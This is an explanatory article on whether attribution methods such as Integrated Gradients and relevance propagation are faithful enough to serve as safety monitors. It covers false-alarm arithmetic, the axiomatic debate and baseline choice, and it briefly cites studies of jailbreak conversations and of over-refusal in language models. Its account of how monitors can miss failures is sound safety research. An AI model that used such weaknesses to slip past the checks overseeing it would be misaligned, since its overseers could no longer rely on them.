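# Whether attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients are reliable enough to serve as safety monitors

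## What are attribution methods, and what would using one as a safety monitor involve?

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts might be pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or sensor readings from a factory. The set of scores is called an attribution. Software can display the scores as colours over the input, producing a heatmap, which some papers call a saliency map or an attention map. Attribution methods belong to the field of explainable AI, and researchers use them mostly on neural networks, whose calculations are too long for a person to follow.

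A model is a function: numbers go in and a number comes out. Take a filter that reads comments on a website and returns a score for how toxic each one is. The quantities that go in are its input features. A very crude filter might use only two of them:

score = 0.6 × (number of insults) + 0.1 × (number of exclamation marks)

Attribution is uncontroversial in a linear model, because each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. For example, if a linear model gives a score of 0.8 to a comment with one insult and two exclamation marks, the insult might contribute 0.6 and the exclamation marks 0.2.

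A model's gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the output changes when that feature changes a little and the others stay fixed. For the crude filter, the gradient is 0.6 and 0.1 for every comment. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a neural network as a composition of functions, in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function (for example, one that replaces negative numbers with zero). With many such layers, the gradient, unlike the filter's, varies from input to input, and it can shrink almost to zero where the score is highest. Once a comment is certain to be rejected, adding or removing one insult hardly changes the score, even though the insults are the reason for the rejection. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding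 up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation instead passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small neural network to filter toxic comments, using 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which human raters had marked 9.7% as toxic. The network gave the sentence "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and the sentence "I am straight" a score of 0.085. Integrated Gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay". According to Liu and Avci, the network learned this association because such words were correlated with toxic labels in the training comments. The word is a spurious cue, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data without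 being a reason for it.

### Detectors and rare events

The toxicity filter is a detector, a function that scores how unsafe an input, an output, or a model's internal state is. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags any case that scores above it. A miss is an unsafe case that the detector fails to flag, and a false alarm is a safe case that it flags. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but also causes more false alarms.

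A safety monitor is a detector in operation, with a threshold and a response for when a score passes it. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a good monitor as one that makes the system safer without stopping it from doing its job. In their example of a monitor for a classifier, misses reduce safety and false alarms reduce availability. They also warn that a measured result holds only for the model and operating conditions tested, so good results on one network may not hold for another. More fundamentally, a monitor in operation has no correct answers to check against. Cheng and colleagues note that a camera system on the road cannot compare its output with the truth about whether a pedestrian is there, so a monitor has to detect errors indirectly, using a second sensor, physical laws, consistency over time, or the way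 the network reached its decision. Attributions might provide that last kind of evidence.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor guide to how many harmful cases it catches or how many of its alarms are right. Liu and Avci's toxic-comment filter was 95.5% accurate. It missed toxic comments in 3.5% of all test cases and raised false alarms in 1.0%. If toxic comments were as common in the test data as in the training data, the filter caught about 64% of them, and about 86% of its alarms were right.

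That 86% precision depends heavily on how common toxic comments are, and most events that a safety monitor is meant to catch are much rarer. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe, and a detector has a recall of 90% and flags 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases, it would flag 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms would be real, a precision of about 1.8%. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 safe case in 1,000. If Liu and Avci's filter were used unchanged on a site where 1 comment in 1,000 is toxic, its precision would drop from 86% to between 5 and 6%.

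What counts as a case also matters. Cheng and colleagues give the realistic example of a driving system that processes ten images a second. If 5% of images triggered a false alarm, that system would raise one every two seconds on average.

### Three jobs for an attribution

People have proposed three ways to use attributions for safety. Engineers can compute an alarm score from the attribution, show the attribution to a human reviewer to explain an alarm that another detector raised, or give it to a regulator or safety board as evidence that a detector relies on the right features. Each use requires a different property, and an attribution can have one of these properties without the others.

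*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), a tool built for self-driving cars in a simulator, is an example of using an attribution as an alarm score. The car's network takes a camera image and returns a steering angle. For each image, ThirdEye computes a gradient-based heatmap, averaged over several slightly noisy copies of the image to smooth it. It then reduces the heatmap to a single score. Stocco and colleagues tried three scores: the average pixel intensity, the change since the previous heatmap, and the error a second network makes in reproducing the heatmap after training only on heatmaps from normal driving. The user chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, ThirdEye sets the threshold from the spread of scores in normal driving, and a score beyond the threshold triggers a warning to the car or the driver. The idea is that the heatmap concentrates on the lane edges in normal driving,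 and that some of it drifts to the background shortly before the car leaves the road.

A safety monitor's score has to correlate with failure early enough to act on, whether or not the heatmap behind it accurately reflects the network's calculation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The example was meant to show that an explanation can help its users and still be false, but it also shows how an inaccurate heatmap could work as a monitor. Flagging every answer with highlighted punctuation would catch every error with no false alarms, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about the model's reasons. Such a system would need access to the right answers, but weaker accidental correlations of this kind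 are quite possible. An accurate heatmap can also fail to warn of an error. If a driving network confidently follows a wrongly painted line, its heatmap may look just like one from normal driving, which would give the monitor nothing to detect.

Attributions might also help detect errors in language models, but the signal is weaker. *DioR* (2025), which concerns a system that decides when a language model should look things up, compares Integrated Gradients scores for answers with and without hallucinations (fluent statements that are false). The scores are more spread out over the question when the model hallucinates, but the paper calls the difference in their distribution "subtle". At the base rates above, a subtle difference means many false alarms. The monitor also has to compute a new attribution for every input. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty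 Quantification* (2024) cites the overhead of computing heatmaps while driving as a reason for caution about using them in a live monitor.

An attribution used to explain an alarm has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. The reviewer with 5,085 alarms and 90 real cases wants to know why the detector raised each alarm, and a wrong explanation can lead them to investigate the wrong thing. But people tend to judge an attribution by its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with their own idea of the right reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about the model's prediction, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

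Suppose a filter like Liu and Avci's flags the comment "This gay pub is disgusting" solely because it contains the word "gay". The score stays high if "disgusting" becomes "lovely", but falls if "gay" is deleted. An attribution that highlights "disgusting" is plausible but unfaithful, and a moderator who relies on it would remove the comment without learning anything about the filter. An attribution that highlights "gay" looks wrong but is faithful, and it is useful because it reveals that the filter is broken. Now suppose the comment says "bar" instead of "pub", and the filter treats it exactly as before. A stable attribution would still highlight the same word. If the highlight moves from one word to the other, the moderator has no reason to trust either version. Stability alone is not enough, however, because a method that always highlights the longest word would pick "disgusting" both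 times, making it stable and plausible but uninformative about the filter.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They treat stability as a possible test of faithfulness. If similar inputs with similar outputs get different explanations, something is wrong with the explanations. The test assumes, as they state, that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Where that assumption fails,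 an attribution that changes between similar inputs may be correct. They doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, so they would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

Engineers who explain alarms in practice often check only whether the explanation is plausible. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients and SHAP to a network that detects faults in a standard simulated chemical plant with 53 variables. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features. For a fault in the reactor's cooling water, both methods identified the reactor temperature, the cooling water's temperature and the cooling water valve. For a disturbance in the composition of a feed, which the network recognised with 99% accuracy, their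 results differed. Integrated Gradients again pointed to the reactor's cooling water, while SHAP pointed to the compressor and the separator. Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative because the variables it identified strayed further from their normal values. But those deviations describe the plant and don't show which variables the network used, so an operator has no way to choose which explanation to follow first.

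A monitor can also raise a correct alarm with a wrong explanation. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026) reports models that correctly judge material with images to be harmful but assign the harm to the wrong target or category, though their explanations are written sentences rather than feature scores. Changing the input and observing the effect is a better check on an explanation than judging whether it seems plausible. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scores the user's words and turns in conversations that got past a chatbot's safeguards, and requires that removing the highly scored parts weaken the unsafe behaviour.

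A faithful explanation of a network may be unreadable. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a monitor for language models that computes its score as a polynomial in the model's internal activations, so anyone can see exactly how much each combination of neurons added to the score. But the combinations are dense and have no obvious meaning to a person. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) gives up some faithfulness for readability. It uses Integrated Gradients to find the words that make a language model refuse a request, then divides each word's score by how common the word is in English so that content words stand out. This is sensible for finding trigger words, but the adjusted scores combine the model's behaviour with word frequency, so they no longer directly explain why the model refused.

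Assurance evidence is the most demanding use of an attribution, because the claim covers inputs that nobody has examined yet. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding Integrated Gradients, saliency maps and similar outputs to the safety documents that England's health service requires for its software, as support for verification. The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. The earlier *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that explanations could give a certification authority confidence, but notes that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking.

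Even a perfectly faithful heatmap describes only one input. If a spurious cue decides 1 case in 1,000, a reviewer who inspects 100 heatmaps chosen at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no trace of it. A certificate would have to cover the inputs that nobody inspected. It is a quantified claim about a stated set of inputs, backed by a proof or a statistical bound. Liu and Avci went beyond single heatmaps. They retrained their filter with a penalty on any attribution to words for identity groups, and the average attribution to "gay" fell from 0.272 to zero. This is weak evidence by itself, because the training directly targeted that number. Stronger evidence came from a behavioural test, in which they put different identity words into the same template sentences and compared the filter's errors. A measure of how unevenly false alarms were spread across the words dropped from 2.77 to 0.01.

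## How do Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation compute their scores?

The simplest attributions for a neural network use the gradient, either alone or multiplied by the feature values as in a linear model. Both fail wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

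ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. As x rises from 0 to 1, f(x) also rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and the gradient multiplied by x both give x a score of 0, even though x is the only feature and the output rose from 0 to 1 because of it. Researchers call this problem saturation.

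### Averaging gradients

Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline, such as a black image, and the real input, gives feature i the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the change in feature i from the baseline to the input.

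For the function above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The integral has no simple formula for a large network, so software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly non-linear. They recommend adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in the output. In the five-point calculation, this check would reveal a shortfall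 of 0.2. It would not catch errors in individual scores that cancel out.

Every point needs its own gradient calculation. At 20 to 300 points per image, a driving system that processes ten images a second would need 200 to 3,000 gradient calculations a second.

SmoothGrad, which Stocco and colleagues used to smooth ThirdEye's heatmaps, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input instead of along a line. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two versions. The signed version averages the gradients themselves, which gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed model whose output at each point is the average of the original model's outputs around that point. The absolute version averages the gradients' absolute values, and its result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other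 half, the signed version scores it 0 and the absolute version scores it 1.

SmoothGrad makes heatmaps less speckled but only slightly relieves saturation. For f at x = 2, with noise whose standard deviation is 1, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the score is about 0.16. Halving the standard deviation lowers the score to about 0.02. The user has to choose the amount of noise, and the scores do not generally add up to the output.

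### The axioms and the dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are properties they think any attribution method should have. They had considered testing methods on data, but no test they could think of could distinguish between a bad attribution, a badly behaved model, and an artefact of altering the input. For example, if scrambling the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output, those pixels may have mattered, or the output may have dropped because the network had never seen a scrambled image.

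Their sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. It also requires a score of 0 for any feature the output does not depend on. The plain gradient fails the first requirement, as the saturation example shows.

An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if the networks are built differently. A method without this property could give different explanations for two networks that learned the same function in separate training runs.

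Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because, at each small step along the line from the baseline to the input, the features' contributions add up to the change in the output. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

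In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies implementation invariance, the second part of sensitivity, completeness, linearity and symmetry. They first argued that only path methods satisfy the first four properties. A path method does the same calculation as Integrated Gradients, but along any chosen route from the baseline to the input. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, guarantees this.

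Both steps were wrong as stated. The first relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that in cost-sharing, a project never gets cheaper when someone demands more of it, and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks don't have these restrictions. A network's output can fall as a feature grows, so its attributions have to allow negative scores, which also allows paths that double back.

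A small example shows what such a path can do. Take f = x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature ½. Now let the path first go once around the square:

- x₁ rises to 1 while x₂ is 0, which changes nothing.
- x₂ rises to 1 and earns the full gain of 1.
- x₁ falls back to 0 and bears a loss of 1.
- x₂ falls back to 0, which again changes nothing.

The path then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1), which adds another 1 to x₂'s score. The final scores are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They still add up to 1, and the other three axioms also hold, but x₁'s score is negative even though the function never decreases as x₁ increases. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least an average over paths, including paths that double back.

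*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the counterexample to the second step. Symmetry restricts the path only when the two features have matching values. For any other input, the path can bend and the method still satisfies the axiom. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, which is still the simplest path with the desired properties.

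Lundstrom and colleagues also corrected a smaller claim, that completeness implies the first part of sensitivity. This is true for paths that never double back, but not in general, because a method could credit the whole change in the output to a feature that had not changed and the total would still be right. Sarpong and Commey still present the implication as general in 2026, so some work that relies on the axioms does not reflect the corrections.

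The repair for the first step is an extra axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual values, then no feature may get a negative score. This rules out the path around the square. Together with completeness, linearity and the second part of sensitivity, it leaves exactly the weighted averages of paths that never double back. (The proof covers smooth models, and it extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the kinks.)

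That is still a large family, and it includes the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. To compute it, one switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Sundararajan and colleagues had already conceded that the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed. Their example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number at every point along the line after the baseline. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because whichever feature switches second produces the whole gain. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients and SHAP may therefore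 both have been working correctly when they directed Gravanis and colleagues to different parts of the chemical plant.

Singling out Integrated Gradients takes more axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that several different sets are enough:

- Among methods that use a single path without doubling back, it is enough to require symmetry and indifference to units, so that converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves its score unchanged. Indifference to units forces the path to have the same shape for every input, and symmetry then forces that shape to be straight.
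- Another set replaces symmetry with proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value.
- A third set compares gradients. If one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change must be at least as large too.
- The last set fixes the scores for simple products and extends them to smooth functions by approximation. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets 100/101 of the credit because it appears 100 times in the product. The Shapley value would split the credit equally.

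So the uniqueness claim holds if the extra axioms are assumed, and it is only as convincing as those axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since economists have proved that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

### Apollo Research's argument

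*Interpretability*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends Integrated Gradients for a different use, measuring how strongly each feature in one layer of a network affects each feature in the next. The paper starts from four of the axioms above and adds a fifth about coordinates. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and no choice of axes for that vector is obviously the right one. If the activations are (3, 4), rotating the axes so that the first points along this vector changes them to (5, 0). The first axis should then get the entire score because nothing else is active.

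With a baseline of zero, the straight line satisfies this requirement because it never leaves the first axis. A path that bends has to leave it, so for some function an inactive axis gets a score. Apollo Research concludes that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies all five requirements. But its proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found and also requires non-decreasing positivity.

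This argument is more persuasive for a detector that reads a model's internal state than for a heatmap over an image. Pixels and words are natural units, so an explanation of a photograph doesn't need to remain valid under a rotation that mixes all its pixels together.

Integrated Gradients also takes less computation than removing features and observing the effect when there are many connections to measure. By Apollo Research's count, measuring every connection between two layers of 1,000 features each by removal would take about a million runs of the network. Integrated Gradients with 50 points would take about 50,000 forward and backward passes. For a single connection, removal is faster because it takes only one run.

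One commenter on the post rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method can satisfy it and that the gradient near the baseline is of no interest. The reply, made without much confidence, was that scores without some fixed total hardly count as attributions, and the post's title deliberately calls the method "decent". The post also departs from completeness in practice. When it combines scores over a dataset, it takes the root mean square to keep positive and negative values from canceling, so the results no longer add up to the output.

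Apollo Research also admits that it has no principled way to choose a baseline. Candidates include zero and the average activation over the training data. But a layer's average activation usually differs from what the layer would compute from the previous layer's average activation, so with average baselines the scores don't add up from one layer to the next.

### What the axioms leave open

The choice of baseline can change the attribution without breaking an axiom. Take f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) again. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives ½ to each feature. With a baseline of (0, 1), only x₁ changes along the line, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The model, input, output and total attribution are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey, who use the mirror image of this example, regard both attributions as valid answers to different questions: why the output is higher than it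 would be with neither feature, and why it is higher than with x₂ alone.

The formula also gives a score of 0 to any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline, however the model uses it. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore always score 0. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird. A safety monitor would have the same problem with a pedestrian in a black coat.

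Integrated Gradients gives a score only to features that differ between the input and the baseline, so whoever picks the baseline decides which features can get one. Suppose an engineer wants to explain why a toxicity filter rejected the comment "This gay pub is disgusting". Every word can get a score if the baseline is an empty text, but if it is the same comment with "gay" changed to "nice", only "gay" can, and it gets the entire difference between the filter's outputs for the two comments. The second baseline is useful to someone who already suspects that word, but it cannot reveal that another word matters more.

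Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero, such as a black image. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros, although this corresponds to no actual text. An output close to zero is not enough by itself. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. Using that picture as the baseline for a picture of an elephant would leave traces of the microscope in the attribution.

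Other researchers average the scores over several baselines, such as a black image and a white one, or a sample of training images. Lundstrom and colleagues show that a version of completeness still holds, with the scores adding up to the output minus the average output on the baselines. But the user still has to choose which images to average over. Researchers have measured how much such choices alter real heatmaps, and have also proved that no attribution method can meet every reasonable requirement at once.

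Even with a fixed baseline, different models can get identical scores. For example, the product x₁ × x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 at (1, 1), and with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½ in both models. Yet setting x₂ to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the average only to ½. If a detector raises an alarm because of two suspicious phrases, a reviewer cannot tell from these scores whether either phrase alone would have raised the output halfway or whether the detector needed both. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the method does not address interactions between features or the network's logic.

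The Integrated Gradients formula is undefined for some inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two numbers, at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, and the gradient does not exist where they are equal. If one feature is even slightly larger at the input, it gets all the credit.

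### Relevance propagation through one neuron

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts by setting the output neuron's relevance equal to its output. The method divides that relevance among the neurons that feed into the output neuron, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input.

If a neuron receives activations of 1 and 2 through weights of 3 and −1, the inputs contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × (−1) = −2, which add up to an output of 1. If the neuron's relevance is also 1, the first input gets 3/1 × 1 = 3 and the second gets −2/1 × 1 = −2. These add up to the neuron's relevance, a property called conservation. When it holds at every layer, the scores on the input features add up to the model's output.

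Dividing by the sum of the contributions inflates the scores when the contributions almost cancel. If the second weight were −1.45, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9, which add up to only 0.1. A relevance of 1 arriving at this neuron from the layer above would then give the inputs scores of 3/0.1 = 30 and −2.9/0.1 = −29. These scores are about ten times larger than before, although the contributions have hardly changed.

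The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the denominator in this example doubles to 0.2, the scores fall to 15 and −14.5, and their total is 0.5. The rule has halved the scores and lost half of the relevance. In general the fraction that survives is z/(z + ε) for a positive sum z, so the rule loses most where the division is least stable. The gamma rule instead boosts the positive weights before dividing, which preserves the total but changes the shares. For the original neuron, with an output of 1 and a relevance of 1, the rules give:

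| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0.1 | 2.73 | −1.82 | 0.91 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 130 | 1.005 | −0.005 | 1 |

At γ = 130, the negative contribution almost disappears from the explanation, even though the neuron's calculation has not changed. A relevance score therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

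How often small denominators matter depends on the network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the epsilon rule is equivalent to an ordinary gradient calculation that replaces the gradient of each non-linear function with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU this ratio is 1, the same as its gradient, so the small denominators cancel out. They don't cancel out for a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output is 0.5 when its input is 0. An input of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 5, and an input of 0.01 gives about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores in networks with sigmoids were concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful, and they suspect this ratio is the reason.

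In ReLU networks, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input, apart from the small effect of ε, so it has the same problem with saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is 0, the rule gives x a score of 0 and all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the formula. The epsilon rule is therefore an exception to Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that relevance propagation avoids saturation.

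DeepLIFT, a related method, avoids it. It compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a baseline and propagates the differences. For the same function with a baseline of 0, it gives x the full score of 1 in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, but DeepLIFT can break completeness in networks that multiply activations together.

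Both DeepLIFT and relevance propagation can violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks that always have the same output:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 both outputs are 1, and with a baseline of (0, 0) Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The relevance propagation scores depend on how the rule treats the constant −1. If the rule ignores the constant when dividing up relevance, the scores are 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Each pair adds up to the output, but the two networks get different scores. If the rule gives the constant a share, as in the form that Ancona and colleagues analyse, both networks get 3 and −1, but these scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

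### Rules for transformers

The neuron above multiplies activations by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations by each other. Their attention layers compute how much weight each word should give to every other word, then use these attention weights to average a second set of computed numbers, called values. The attention weights and the values both depend on the input, so the original rules provide no way to divide the credit between them.

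AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) supplies the missing rules, and *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) restates them. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. For example, if a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, the weight and the value each get 1.

Attention weights come from softmax, a function that turns a list of raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The relevance propagation rule for softmax gives each raw score xᵢ the relevance xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × R), where sᵢ is the resulting weight, Rᵢ is the relevance that arrived at that weight, and R is the total that arrived at all the weights. Suppose the raw scores are 2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second. The first raw score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88)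 = 0.24 and the second gets 0. About three quarters of the relevance has disappeared, so this step does not conserve relevance. The loss grows as one weight approaches 1, which is another form of saturation.

One way around this is to leave out the softmax. In their test on a vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias sent relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention layer. A part of the image whose only role is to direct attention elsewhere then receives no relevance. This omission could be serious in a safety detector if an investigator needs to find the words that direct the detector's attention to a harmful phrase.

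AttnLRP's software also needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias wrote DynamicLRP to remove this restriction. Any network is built from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, and deep-learning software already records these operations to compute gradients. DynamicLRP assigns a relevance rule to each type of operation and follows the same record backwards.

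The record leaves out numbers that are not needed to compute gradients. For example, the gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to both a and b, whatever their values, so the software does not store those values. But a relevance rule needs them to decide how to divide the credit. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it creates a placeholder, which the paper calls a promise. It continues backwards until it finds stored numbers from which it can recompute a and b, then divides the credit.

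For addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. This avoids small denominators, but the scores no longer show whether each number raised or lowered the sum. For contributions of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1, the rule gives 0.6 and 0.4, where the unadjusted rule for a neuron gave 3 and −2. The number that reduced the sum now has a positive score, and an investigator who read that score as evidence for the alarm would get the direction of its effect wrong.

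DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including language models, image classifiers and speech recognisers. This is good evidence that the software will run on new architectures, but it does not show that the rules are right. On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP produced 9.7 attributions a second, AttnLRP produced 6, and multiplying the gradient by the input produced about 60. Integrated Gradients needed more than the 12 gigabytes of memory available, so Lee and Millan Arias could not measure its true speed.

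Another test of DynamicLRP used two language models that answer questions by pointing to a passage in a text. The word or word fragment with the highest score lay inside the correct answer in 93.7% of cases for one model and 95.1% for the other, and inside the answer the model chose in 97.5% and 98.6% of cases. The second pair of figures is closer to a measure of faithfulness because it concerns the model's own choice. But a program that highlighted the model's answer would score 100% on that measure without tracing how the model computed it.

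## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested, and what do the tests find?

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody knows the correct attribution. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures a property that a faithful attribution should have, rather than comparing the attribution with the correct one.

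People first judged attributions by intuition, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that if a heatmap of a dog photograph highlights the grass, a viewer cannot tell whether the heatmap is wrong or the network really relied on the grass. A more systematic test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest scores fall inside a box that a person drew around the object, but this still measures agreement with where a person would look.

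### Removing the highest-scoring features

A deletion test removes features from highest to lowest score and records the model's output after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features back in the same order, and the output should rise quickly. For text, comprehensiveness measures how much removing the top words changes the output, and sufficiency measures how well the top words alone preserve it.

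A feature can be sufficient for an output without being necessary for it. Suppose a toxicity filter returns 1 if a comment contains at least one insult and 0 otherwise, and a comment contains two insults. Deleting one insult leaves the output at 1, so that insult looks unimportant. Adding the same insult to an empty comment raises the output from 0 to 1, so it looks like the whole reason for the score.

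A more general problem is that a pixel can't be removed, because the network needs a number for every one. The tester instead replaces it with a constant, such as the average colour, which produces an image unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the output may then fall simply because the image is unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images look unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images with the same share of pixels replaced, and accuracy reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost percentage points, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

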